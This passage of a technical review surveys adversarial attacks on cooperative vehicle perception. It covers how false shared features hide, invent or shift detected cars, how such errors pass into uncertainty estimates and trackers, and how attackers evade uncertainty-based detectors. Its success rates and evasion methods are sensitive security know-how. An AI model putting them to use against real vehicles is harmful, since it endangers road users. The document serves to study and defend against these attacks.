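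Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to approximate the solution. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the features raises L fastest, and takes a step that way. If the total change now exceeds the size limit, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted value. It then repeats these steps.

PGD is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's structure and parameters. A black-box attacker, who lacks these, can query the model many times, but this is usually too slow on the road. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model and hopes that a change computed for it also misleads the real one.

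### The first results, from 2021

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) began this line of work in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*. They attacked V2VNet, an intermediate-fusion detector, on lidar data simulated from recordings of real traffic. The attacker knew the model's parameters and tried to cause as many errors as possible, without targeting a particular object. When there were several attackers, they computed their changes jointly. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7, and the number of vehicles includes the attackers.

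| Vehicles | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.19 | 7.55 | – | – |
| 4 | 89.93 | 52.31 | 28.31 | 12.07 |
| 6 | 92.94 | 76.18 | 54.50 | 35.13 |

No feature value could change by more than 0.1. Random noise within the same limit had no effect on detection, so the damage came from the direction of the change, not its size.

A dishonest vehicle has less influence when more honest vehicles share their features. If a detector averages the vehicles' feature maps, one sender contributes half of the average with two vehicles and a sixth with six. V2VNet combines features in a more complex way, but the trend is the same. The junction example has only two connected vehicles, the worst case in the table.

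Attackers also did more damage when they coordinated. With four vehicles, two attackers reduced AP to 28.31 when they worked together and to 39.02 when each ignored the other's changes.

The transfer attack was much weaker. With two vehicles, changes computed on a separately trained substitute barely reduced AP, from 82.19 to 81.31. Two networks with the same design and training data can encode a scene differently, for instance by storing the same information in a different order. When Tu and colleagues used intercepted feature maps to make the substitute's encoding resemble the victim's, AP fell to 72.45, compared with 7.55 under the white-box attack.

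### Removing or adding a chosen object

An attacker who wants to cause a crash needs to control which object disappears. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues objected that the earlier attack lacked this control and used every vehicle's data from the frame under attack. In traffic, the attacker must send the false message before some of those data exist. Zhang and colleagues instead prepare the change from the previous frame and adapt it to the next one, which gives the attacker one lidar cycle, about 100 ms, for the computation.

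Researchers attacked early and intermediate fusion, using one dishonest vehicle in each case. For early fusion, the attacker computes which laser points a sensor would have recorded if an object were present or absent, so this attack doesn't need the detector's parameters, unlike the one on intermediate fusion. In simulated scenes, every version succeeded in more than 86% of cases.

They also ran tests with three real vehicles that carried lidar and used Baidu's Apollo driving software. They report that the attacks ran in real time and triggered hazards such as collisions and emergency braking. The real-world data come from eight scenarios at a test site, which is enough to show that the attack is feasible outside a simulator but not how often it would work in ordinary traffic.

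SOMBRA, a white-box attack from 2025, removes objects from the output of detectors that use attention to combine features. Attention weights each sender's features according to their content, so the attacker's message can influence its own weight. In a plain average, that weight is fixed at one in *n*. Additional honest vehicles may therefore offer less protection with attention than in the 2021 results.

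Liu and colleagues compared three attacks on the same simulated dataset, OPV2V, with one dishonest vehicle and one target object:

| Attack | Removal succeeded | Spoofing succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 63.54% | 31.99% |
| Zhang and colleagues' 2023 attack | 100% | 80.98% |
| SOMBRA | 100% | not applicable |

Adding a car was harder than hiding one. But these rates come from decoding the attacker's message separately, so they measure whether the message described the false scene. The ego vehicle's combined output could still be correct if features from honest vehicles outweighed the false ones.

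PosePert, the 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues, shifts the detected position of a real car by about half a metre in each frame, rather than hiding or adding an object. The attack again involves one attacker who knows the perception model, and vehicles that use intermediate fusion. The shifted box overlapped the attacker's intended box with an IoU above 0.5 in 75% to 94% of single-frame tests on simulated and recorded data.

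Ordinary accuracy scores can miss such an attack. If the detected box for a 1.8 m wide car is the right size but 0.5 m too far to the side, it still has an IoU of 0.57 with the true box. At a threshold of 0.5, AP counts that box as correct.

### Vehicles with different models

These feature attacks were designed mainly for vehicles that run the same model. In a mixed fleet, vehicles have different sensors and feature extractors, and a translation module converts incoming features into a form the ego vehicle can use. This variety might protect the fleet, because the attacker no longer has a copy of every network.

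In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tested that expectation with an attack called HetPoison. The attacker trains a network in advance on a substitute detector, and on the road this network produces the false features in a single pass. An attack has 100 ms available per frame. HetPoison takes about 2 ms on an embedded computer, while the strongest conventional search took 2.3 to 28.6 seconds on the same hardware.

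The attack uses one compromised sender to try to remove the other vehicles' detections. The table gives average precision (AP) at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on a simulated dataset, for five systems that translate features in different ways. The attacker used a substitute from the same family as the victim's system.

| System | No attack | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 89.9 | 6.3 |
| UniTrans | 88.2 | 12.8 |
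| HEAL | 86.6 | 20.0 |
| CodeFilling | 87.6 | 70.9 |
| GenComm | 88.0 | 76.8 |

CodeFilling withstood the attack better because it reduces features to entries in a fixed codebook, which limits what an attacker can send. GenComm regenerates features using fresh random noise, which an attacker who computes a change in one pass cannot account for.

The permitted changes were large, unlike the barely perceptible ones in the 2021 study. At the setting in the table, each feature value could change by as much as the ego vehicle's own value at that point, or by the average over the map if that was greater. Random changes of this size reduced AP from 89.9 to 71.6 for STAMP and from 86.6 to 74.4 for HEAL, and HetPoison reduced it far more.

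HetPoison also removed objects that the ego vehicle had detected with its own lidar and that no other vehicle could see. It removed 39% of them with HEAL and 51% with STAMP. Honest local data therefore don't guarantee a correct detection once the network has merged them with false features. The output didn't look disturbed either. With HEAL, false boxes per frame fell from 4.1 to 2.5, so the output contained fewer objects and fewer visible mistakes.

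The results were similar on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded by two connected vehicles and two roadside units. In the lidar-only setting, HEAL's AP fell from 74.4 to 29.0. Replacing the attacker's honest features with zeros changed AP by at most 1.1 points in these tests. A collaborator that had contributed almost nothing to average accuracy could therefore still lower the ego vehicle's AP by about 45 points by sending false data. Wang and colleagues did not test the attack on moving vehicles.

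### Delaying the detections

An attacker can also delay all of the ego vehicle's detections until they are too late to use. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song et al., AAAI 2026) attacks the last step of detection. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them in pairs to discard duplicates. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so CP-FREEZER alters the shared features to make the detector propose many plausible boxes that overlap little. Against one detector, AttFusion, it raised the average number of proposed boxes per frame from 44 to 1,236.

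The attack assumes one compromised vehicle, intermediate fusion and white-box access. Its effect varied with the detector and the graphics processor. Wang and colleagues counted the attack as successful on any frame that took longer than 1.5 seconds to process.

| Detector | Processor | Time without attack | Time under attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAlign | RTX 2080 Super | 0.050 s | 4.078 s | 100% |
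| AttFusion | RTX 2080 Super | 0.039 s | 2.981 s | 99.61% |
| V2VAM | RTX 2080 Super | 0.042 s | 1.011 s | 15.26% |
| CoAlign | RTX 4090 | 0.021 s | 1.728 s | 99.76% |
| AttFusion | RTX 4090 | 0.018 s | 1.290 s | 1.07% |
| V2VAM | RTX 4090 | 0.023 s | 0.478 s | 0% |

The 100% success rate claimed in the abstract for a "real-world vehicle testbed" comes from simulated data. The RTX 2080 Super is in a test vehicle's computer, but the researchers fed that computer the OPV2V dataset. They measured real computing time and did not attack a car in traffic.

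A three-second delay would be serious at the junction. The oncoming car travels 42 m in that time, so if it was last detected 70 m away, it is only 28 m away when the next result arrives. The uncertainty computed for the old box applies only to the old frame, so the planner can't account for this movement unless it also considers the detection's age.

### How realistic is white-box access?

The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know and in how closely the tests resembled driving.

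| Attack | Fusion | Knowledge of the model | Attackers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Intermediate | Parameters; a weaker version needs intercepted features | 1 to 3 | Simulated lidar |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Early and intermediate | None needed for early fusion, parameters for intermediate | 1 | Simulation and three real vehicles |
| SOMBRA | Intermediate | Parameters | 1 | Simulated data, in Liu and colleagues' comparison |
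| PosePert | Intermediate | Parameters of the perception model | 1 | Simulated and recorded data, simulated driving |
| HetPoison | Intermediate, differing models | A substitute model | 1 | Simulated and recorded data |
| CP-FREEZER | Intermediate | Parameters | 1 | Simulated data on a vehicle's computer |

Tu and colleagues considered the perception model's parameters difficult to obtain in practice and regarded transfer attacks as the more realistic threat. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a vehicle must have the model installed to take part, so an attacker who controls the vehicle has a copy. Their argument is strong when all vehicles run the same model, as most intermediate-fusion methods require. But it assumes that the attacker can read the parameters out of the vehicle's computer, which a manufacturer could make harder.

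Mixed fleets weaken the argument, since the attacker's car then contains only its own manufacturer's feature extractor. But HetPoison shows that an attack trained on one system can still work on some others. An attack network trained against HEAL reduced STAMP's AP to 7.2, almost as low as one trained against STAMP itself, and a network trained against STAMP reduced HEAL's AP to 20.4. Networks trained on other systems had much less effect on UniTrans, whose AP stayed between 56.4 and 80.0, and little effect on CodeFilling, whose AP stayed near 85.

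So an attacker may not need the victim's exact model if the substitute handles features in a similar way. These experiments did give the attacker one advantage, because the training data came from a separate part of the same dataset as the test scenes. An attacker using their own recordings might do worse. The attacker also needs the other vehicles' broadcast features, though slightly outdated ones hardly weakened the attack.

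The debate hardly matters for late fusion, because a compromised vehicle can leave an object out of the list of detections it shares without knowing anything about the receiver's detector.

### From a missing box to a collision

The simulated left turn in the SABER paper ended in a collision after Liu and colleagues deleted the oncoming vehicle directly from the turning car's obstacle input. They ran the simulation once and did not send false features through a detector, so the result shows what a lasting removal can do but not how often an attack would achieve one.

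Objects are still easiest to erase in the hidden lane. On V2X-Real, every attack that Wang and colleagues tested against mixed fleets erased 80% to 100% of the objects that only the collaborator had seen, because no other vehicle's data supported them. At the junction, only the second car can see the oncoming vehicle. If the second car sends features computed as though the lane were empty, the ego vehicle has no data to contradict them.

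The removal has to last long enough for the ego vehicle's tracker to drop any existing track of the object. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of a tracker that runs at 30 frames per second and drops an established object only after 60 consecutive missed detections, or two seconds. If the second car starts lying after the ego vehicle has begun to track the oncoming vehicle, such a tracker would keep the oncoming vehicle for the next 28 m of its approach. The tracker has no existing track to keep if the second car lies from the beginning.

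Smaller errors can also build up over time. Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran PosePert in CARLA with the victim's driving software reacting to the false detections. In one version, they gradually shifted the detected position of a neighbouring car towards the victim's lane. The tracker followed the false path, the prediction module extended it into a lane change, and the victim braked unnecessarily in 75% of scenarios. In the other version, they shifted the detected position of an approaching car away from the victim's path, which increased the collision risk in 40% of scenarios. The attacker did not know how the victim's tracking, prediction or planning worked.

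## How does the uncertainty estimate fail when a shared input is false?

False shared data can produce a wrong bounding box with low uncertainty, remove a box along with its uncertainty estimate, or raise the uncertainty of correct boxes. Researchers have measured the resulting detection errors in shared perception and, in a few simulations, their effect on driving. They rarely recorded box uncertainty in the same tests, so part of the evidence in the table is inferred from how the detectors and trackers work.

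| Failure | Possible effect on driving | Evidence in shared perception |
|---|---|---|
| An invented object has a small box uncertainty | Braking on a clear road | Measurements of invented objects; inference for their box uncertainty |
| A hidden object has no box | Turning into another vehicle's path | Measurements |
| A shifted box keeps its usual variance | Late or unnecessary braking | Measurements of position and confidence; inference for the variance |
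| Uncertainty rises on correct boxes | Unnecessary braking, loss of good data | Mostly inference |
| High stated confidence gives false features more weight | Missed vehicles where the receiver's view is poor | Measurements of lost accuracy, but not of how much of it confidence causes |
| The tracker follows a false detection | A wrong predicted path | Measurements for position errors; calculation for the effect of the stated variance |

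### An invented object with a precise position

Suppose the second car at the junction alters its features so that the ego vehicle detects a car on an empty stretch of road. The loss in direct modelling compares each predicted coordinate with the true one. A box around empty road has no true coordinates, so the variance output never trains on such boxes and learns only how precisely the detector places real cars. If the false features resemble those of a clearly visible car, the false box should get a low variance.

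While developing the PosePert attack, Zhang and colleagues made false features more convincing by computing the features that a car would produce at the false position and multiplying them by a constant. In the encoder they used, feature values grow roughly in proportion to the number of laser returns, so the amplified features should resemble those of a car that the lidar captures very well. In one example, raising the constant from 1 to 3 raised the detector's confidence from 0.73 to 0.95. While confidence kept rising, the box's overlap with the position the attacker wanted peaked at an IoU of 0.71 and then fell to about 0.6, because the strongest amplification distorted the box.

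That example concerns a real car moved to a false position, and the study did not measure box variance. The example supports the mechanism, but nobody has yet shown directly that invented cars get small spreads.

Valdenegro-Toro notes that a false detection could stop a vehicle suddenly or switch off its autonomous mode. For example, a car travelling at 14 m/s might detect a nonexistent stationary vehicle 20 m ahead, with a stated standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the planner leaves a margin of two standard deviations, the car has 19.6 m to stop and must brake hard, at 5.0 m/s².

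A larger spread would make this planner brake harder. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the same rule leaves 16 m, and the car must brake at 6.1 m/s² for a vehicle that isn't there. Box uncertainty describes where an object is, assuming it exists. To avoid braking, the planner would need a reliable probability that the object exists, or a rule that treats very uncertain boxes as probably false.

### A hidden object has no box to measure

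If the attacker hides the oncoming car, the detector outputs no box for it, so no method that attaches uncertainty to boxes can flag the car, however well the variance output is trained.

Hiding an object can even make the remaining boxes look more reliable on average. Suppose a frame has four boxes with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.3 m, and the last belongs to the distant oncoming car. When the attacker hides that car, the average falls from 0.5 m to 0.23 m, and a monitor that tracks average uncertainty would report an improvement.

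Several attacks have produced this failure in shared detectors. The 2025 paper *From Threat to Trust* introduces one of them, SOMBRA, and reports that it succeeded in 99% of cases, both at removing one chosen object and at removing many at once. SOMBRA changed the features by less than 1% and needed no knowledge of any vehicle other than the victim.

To warn of a hidden object, the vehicle needs uncertainty estimates for locations as well as for bounding boxes. One option is a map that divides the road into cells and records how well the sensors cover each one. Hao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception*, compute such a map for drones that share detections. For lidar, they count the laser points in each cell, scale the count to between 0 and 1, and subtract the result from 1 to get the uncertainty. Cells that are far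 away or behind an obstacle have few or no points, so their uncertainty is close to 1.

At the junction, the lorry blocks every laser beam into the oncoming lane, so the ego vehicle's own map would show an uncertainty of 1 there. The second car can't change that value, because it comes only from the ego vehicle's lidar. The planner could therefore use it to identify that an empty lane in the merged output is based entirely on another vehicle's data. The list of boxes can't be used for this, because it looks the same whether the ego vehicle has seen that the lane is empty or can't see the lane at all.

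Such a map shows where information is missing, but not how likely the lane is to be occupied. That probability can be estimated from the traffic flow and the length of the hidden stretch. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use the oncoming lane at 14 m/s, arriving at random and 84 m apart on average. A hidden stretch 70 m long then contains at least one vehicle about 57% of the time. If the second car reports an empty lane, and such reports omit an existing vehicle 1% of the time, the probability that the lane is occupied falls to 1.3%. If the omission rate is 10%, it falls only to about 12%.

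The planner should treat those two results very differently, but it can't determine from the ego vehicle's sensors which error rate applies. The rate includes deliberate omissions, so it depends on the sender's honesty as well as its detector. The ego vehicle must also keep its own coverage separate from the coverage others claim. If it marked the lane as seen because the second car reported seeing it, the attacker could remove both the car in that lane and the warning that the lane was unseen.

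The detector's own confidence map is a poor substitute for an uncertainty estimate. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Where2comm* that a low confidence score at a location can mean either that no object is there or that the vehicle can't see well enough to tell.

### A shifted box with an ordinary variance

In the earlier 2 m example, a shifted box with an unchanged variance was wrong by 5.5 standard deviations. The closest measurement of a shared detector's response to such a shift is of its confidence. Zhang and colleagues used one attacker to shift the detected positions of real cars by 0.5 to 2 m in single frames, and recorded the detector's average confidence before and after. They compared PosePert with a version of PGD limited to one step per frame, which seldom moved the box to its target. An attack succeeded if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the box at the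 position the attacker wanted.

| Detector and data | PosePert: success | PosePert: change in confidence | PGD: success | PGD: change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75.0% | −0.09 | 14.0% | −0.03 |
| V2VNet, simulated | 94.0% | −0.04 | 9.0% | −0.06 |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 93.3% | −0.11 | 15.1% | −0.06 |
| AttFusion, recorded | 76.0% | −0.04 | 18.5% | −0.06 |

Confidence fell slightly in every test, but the drop is a poor indicator of whether the box moved. For V2VNet and for the recorded data, confidence fell further under the attack that usually failed than under the one that usually succeeded. The drops are small partly because the PosePert attack is trained with a penalty for any loss of confidence in the shifted box.

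We can only infer whether the box variance would have behaved the same way. Huang and colleagues measured the NLL of direct modelling under PGD, but a worse NLL doesn't show whether the variance stayed the same or rose too little.

Small shifts are hard to detect even with a well-calibrated variance. For a box with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a shift of 0.5 m is an error of 2.5 standard deviations. If errors follow a normal distribution when there is no attack, about 1.2% of them are at least this large. With twenty boxes per frame, an error of this size would appear in a given coordinate about once every four frames, so a planner that treated each one as an attack would raise false alarms constantly in ordinary traffic.

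An error of half a metre can still make a vehicle in the lane appear to be beside it. In some of Zhang and colleagues' simulated driving tests, a stopped vehicle slightly blocked the victim's lane, and PosePert shifted its detected position out of the lane. When the victim braked late, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst run, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left.

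### Higher uncertainty on correct detections

An attack can also raise a box's uncertainty while leaving its position correct, if the false features make the merged data resemble those of a distant or partly hidden car.

Higher uncertainty is reasonable when the incoming data disagree. The estimate fails when it rises as much on correct boxes as on wrong ones, because the planner then cannot tell which boxes are wrong and must treat everything with caution.

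Suppose a car follows another at 14 m/s and is set to keep a gap of at least 1.5 seconds, or 21 m. The detected gap is 25 m, and the planner subtracts two standard deviations to be safe. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the planner uses a gap of 24 m and the car keeps its speed. If an attacker raises the standard deviation to 5 m, the planner uses a gap of 15 m and the car brakes, although the detected gap is correct.

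The evidence for this failure comes mainly from outside shared perception. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead from one car's camera images. Under a single-step gradient attack, larger changes to the images required longer prediction intervals to reach a given coverage. The intervals were intended to widen as the estimates became less reliable, but because the cruise controller uses them, an attacker can influence the controller by altering the images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes a harmful case in which an attacker changes an input so that the set of predicted answers still contains the right one but becomes much larger and less useful.

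The closest measurement in shared perception is the PGD comparison in the table above. That attack rarely moved a box to its target, but it lowered average confidence by 0.03 to 0.06. A drop this small would matter mainly for boxes already near the confidence threshold below which the detector discards them. No comparable figures exist for box variance.

A rule that deletes uncertain boxes would make the failure more dangerous. If the planner ignored every box with a standard deviation above 2 m, an attacker could hide the oncoming car by raising its box's uncertainty past that limit, without removing the box from the detector's output.

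The ego vehicle can also lose good data by blaming the wrong sender, as in the attack described in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*. If it excludes an honest car that was the only one able to see the hidden lane, it loses its view of that lane.

### Confidence decides what vehicles send and how much it counts

In some systems, confidence affects the detections before any planner uses it. Sending a full feature map several times a second takes a lot of bandwidth, so vehicles can use confidence to choose which parts to send. Where2comm is the best-known system of this kind. Hu and colleagues report that it beat two leading detectors on simulated data while sending less than a hundred-thousandth as much information.

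Each vehicle in Where2comm computes a confidence map, which gives every cell of the road a score *C* between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object. It also computes a request map, *R* = 1 − *C*, which is high where the vehicle would benefit from other vehicles' data. The exchange then works as follows:

1. In the first round, every vehicle sends the features from its own highest-confidence cells, together with its request map.
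2. In later rounds, a sender multiplies its own confidence in each cell by the receiver's request for that cell. It sends features only from the cells with the highest products.
3. The receiver recovers the sender's confidence map from the request map in the message, as 1 − *R*. For each cell, it computes an attention weight from the features and multiplies that weight by the sender's confidence.

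At the junction, suppose the ego vehicle has a confidence of 0.05 for a cell in the hidden lane and the second car has 0.9. The request is 0.95, and the product is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. For a cell where both vehicles see the lorry with a confidence of 0.9, the product is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The second car therefore sends its features for the hidden lane first, which is the right choice if the vehicles are honest.

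The same rules cause two problems when a vehicle is dishonest. The request map shows every receiver where the ego vehicle's view is weakest. A sender can also raise its weight by overstating its confidence, as in UECP. If it reports a confidence of 1 in a cell instead of an honest 0.3, its weight there more than triples, provided its features stay the same.

Other systems use stated uncertainty in a similar way. In the drone system by Hao and colleagues, a sender's uncertainty affects which cells it sends, how much attention the receiver gives them, and the final weight of their contents. On honest data, wrong predictions had clearly higher uncertainty than correct ones, which is good support for the design, but they did not test it with a sender that states a false uncertainty.

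Late fusion has a simpler form of the problem. When two boxes overlap heavily, the usual step for removing duplicates keeps the one with the higher confidence. If the correct box has a confidence of 0.85, an attacker can send a shifted copy with a confidence of 0.99, and the detector will discard the correct one.

### The Pretend Benign attack

*Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses confidence to choose where to place false features, to try to make the attacker look like an honest collaborator. Earlier attacks changed features everywhere and produced many false boxes, which defences could easily detect.

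The attack compares three confidence maps: the ego vehicle's, the attacker's and that of the merged output. It uses two thresholds to sort the road into regions, and then pursues a different aim in each:

- Where confidence is high, it leaves most detections intact, because obvious errors there would expose the attacker.
- Where the ego vehicle only weakly detects a real object, it lowers the score so that the object disappears.
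- Where the ego vehicle has too little evidence to contradict a false object, it raises the score so that one appears.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, studied this attack on Where2comm and argue that the system is vulnerable for three reasons. Where2comm favours data for the places where the ego vehicle is unsure, which are the places the attack targets. It sends fewer features, so there is less overlapping data to check a sender against. Its attention step may also give false features a large weight if they match the stated confidence.

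They tested the attack on OPV2V, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model. When there were several attackers, each computed its changes independently.

| Attackers | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 | False boxes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 6.04 |

One attacker reduced AP at the 0.5 threshold from 0.91 to 0.37 but added fewer than two false boxes per frame. AP was only 0.42 at a threshold of 0.3, which accepts badly placed boxes. Most of the loss therefore probably came from vehicles that the detector no longer reported, and it gives no box uncertainty for those vehicles.

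Ordinary PGD, which doesn't use confidence to choose regions, did even more damage. It reduced AP to 0.04 but produced 29.81 false boxes per frame, so it would be much easier to notice.

The results also don't show how much of the damage comes from Where2comm's use of confidence. He and colleagues argue from Where2comm's equations that it amplifies the attack. Their measurements show that a confidence-driven system is vulnerable, but they did not run the same attack on a detector that shares complete feature maps, so they can't establish whether Where2comm is more vulnerable than other systems.

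The supplement to *Pretend Benign* (2025) reports a similar loss on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles. AP fell from 0.55 to 0.15 at a threshold of 0.5, and from 0.68 to 0.24 at 0.3. Under PGD, AP was 0.09 at the stricter threshold but 0.54 at the looser one. So PGD seems to have mainly shifted boxes, while Pretend Benign removed many vehicles from the output or gave them very low scores.

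The attack was weaker when the attacker and victim used different models. Across six combinations on OPV2V, the smallest drop in AP at a threshold of 0.7 was from 0.81 to 0.77, and the largest was from 0.89 to 0.50.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that such attacks often endanger the victim, because a vehicle's blind spots tend to be far away. In the scene they examined, the nearest false detection was more than 20 m from the victim. But distance alone does not make an error harmless. An error several lanes away may have no effect on an open road, but at a junction the safety of a turn can depend on a car hidden 70 m away.

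### The error passes to the tracker

The tracker combines detections over time, so a false detection can affect the vehicle's picture of the road in later frames. In MOT-CUP, the size of this effect depends on the detection's stated variance.

For one coordinate, let *P* be the variance of the Kalman filter's prediction and *V* the stated variance of the detection. The filter moves its estimate a fraction *K* = *P* / (*P* + *V*) of the way from the prediction to the detection. This fraction is called the gain, and the new estimate has variance (1 − *K*)*P*.

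Suppose the prediction is exactly right and has a variance of 1 m², and a false measurement arrives 3 m away. The table shows the result for two stated variances of the false measurement. The last row assumes that an honest measurement with a variance of 0.04 m² follows and that the filter adds no uncertainty between frames.

| | Stated variance 0.04 m² | Stated variance 4 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.96 | 0.20 |
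| Error of the new estimate | 2.9 m | 0.6 m |
| Standard deviation the filter then states | 0.20 m | 0.89 m |
| Error left after one honest measurement | 1.5 m | 0.03 m |

With the small variance, the estimate is wrong by 2.9 m but the filter's standard deviation is only 0.2 m, so the error is about fifteen standard deviations. The filter then gives the next genuine measurement too little weight and corrects only half the error. With the large variance, the error stays within one standard deviation, and a single genuine measurement nearly removes it.

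Trackers normally reject a match if the detection lies too far from the prediction. In this example, the expected difference between prediction and measurement has a standard deviation of 1.02 m when the stated variance is small, so a difference of 3 m would fall just within a limit of three standard deviations. MOT-CUP's second round of matching is more permissive. In the experiments with the SORT tracker, Su and colleagues allowed matches up to an average NLL of 1,000. If coordinates are in metres, a detection 3 m away with a stated standard deviation of 0.2 m has an NLL of only about 112 in that coordinate.

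If a detection matches no existing track, MOT-CUP starts a new track with the detection's position and box uncertainty. It would therefore treat an invented car with low box uncertainty as a precisely located object from the start.

An attacker can also avoid large jumps by shifting a box in the same direction in each frame. The basic Kalman filter assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, so its uncertainty estimate falls when measurements agree. These shifts are not independent, so the filter assigns lower uncertainty to a wrong position.

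The tracker also estimates speed. At ten frames a second, if a car's detected position is off to one side by 0.2 m in one frame and 0.4 m in the next, the car appears to move sideways at 2 m/s. A predictor that continued this motion for two seconds would place the car 4 m to the side, more than the width of a typical lane.

Zhang and colleagues measured this build-up with PosePert. Shifts of at most 0.5 m in each of three frames produced a tracking error of about 1.4 m, and the predicted path was then off by an average of roughly 3 to 5 m. The attack also worked when the victim used a predictor the attacker had not prepared for, which suggests that most of the damage occurs in the tracker.

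In the simulated runs where a neighbouring car seemed to move into the victim's lane, the attack cut the victim's speed by an average of 11.7 km/h, or about half, within a second. These tests did not measure box variance, so they show how a position error can grow into a large drop in speed, but not how much a higher uncertainty estimate would have reduced that drop.

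## Can an attacker target the uncertainty estimate itself?

The attacks in the previous sections targeted the detections, and any change in uncertainty was a side effect. An attacker could also choose false data to make the uncertainty too low or too high. Early researchers had hoped that uncertainty would expose attacks.

### Uncertainty as a detector of attacks

Using uncertainty to detect attacks depends on attacked inputs looking unfamiliar to the network. If an adversarial perturbation moves an image away from everything the network saw in training, epistemic uncertainty should rise, and a simple threshold could flag the image. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a network fifty times with dropout. The results had a clearly different spread for attacked images than for normal images or images with random noise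 of the same size. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, report that this method caught 96% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1% false alarms. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, also distinguished attacked images from normal ones by the entropy of a dropout network's predictions.

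Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, objected that research had concentrated on simple datasets such as handwritten digits. They tested a dropout network on photographs of cats and dogs and compared two measures. Predictive entropy, *H*, is high when the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes. Mutual information is high only when the passes disagree with one another:

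*I* = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction).

If every pass gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, entropy is 1 bit and mutual information is zero. If half the passes give "cat" 99% and the other half give "dog" 99%, entropy is still 1 bit, but mutual information is 0.92 bits. An ambiguous photograph should therefore raise only entropy, while an unfamiliar one should raise both.

The table shows results for the smaller of two attack sizes. AUROC here measures how well attacked images can be told apart from unattacked ones, not wrong detections from correct ones.

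| Attack | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information | Attacks that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient (one step) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| Momentum iterative | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |

Mutual information did only slightly better than chance. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 would mean that a threshold with 5% false alarms catches only about 22% of the attacked images. At ten frames a second, that threshold would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

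The entropy results are worse than chance because iterative attacks push the probability of one wrong class towards 1, which makes the network more confident than it is on ordinary photographs. Flagging unusually low entropy would have worked well in this test, but an attacker could evade that rule by stopping while entropy is at an ordinary level. Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so an attack that drives entropy to zero does the same to mutual information. On handwritten digits, they found "holes" in dropout's uncertainty estimates, where the network confidently classified meaningless images, and they do not claim that dropout alone is a convincing defence.

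Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, applied the idea to segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and can estimate an uncertainty for each one. A follow-up, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), lists two practical advantages: the method leaves the segmentation model unchanged and needs no knowledge of how the attacker computed the perturbation. However, it may still fail against an attacker who knows about the detector.

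### Printed patches and object detectors

In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) tested object detectors in the physical world. They printed 60 patterned patches designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there, and twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them in public places. The patches caused a false detection of some kind in 17% to 38% of the photographs, depending on the detector.

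Braunegg and colleagues first trained a separate network to find such patches, using artificial images with patches pasted in. It found 98% of the photographed patches, with an AP of 0.943 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. But a version trained on patches of random noise reached 0.936, so the patches could probably be detected from colour, shape and texture alone, which are visible signs that a false feature map from another vehicle lacks.

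The researchers then tested whether uncertainty could identify detections caused by patches, a method that requires no examples of the attack. They applied dropout near the end of a standard detector and measured how much the predicted class varied between passes. Patches caused 273 of the 4,428 detections in the test photographs, and the researchers judged uncertainty effective at identifying these.

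False detections are so outnumbered that even a good detector raises many false alarms. A threshold that caught 90% of the 273 patch detections and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would produce 246 correct flags and 416 false alarms. Like box uncertainty, the method can't respond to hidden objects.

The patches were also easy to detect because nobody had designed them to lower uncertainty, and they came from attacks on detectors other than the one tested. Many caused the detector to report a different class from the one the attacker intended. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that uncertainty worked well because such detections lie near the boundary between classes.

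### How an attacker gets past the threshold

An attacker who knows about the threshold can include it in the optimisation. According to Ledda and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017 against the dropout detector that had caught 96% of attacks. They evaded it in 98% of cases, but had to change the images noticeably more than in an ordinary attack.

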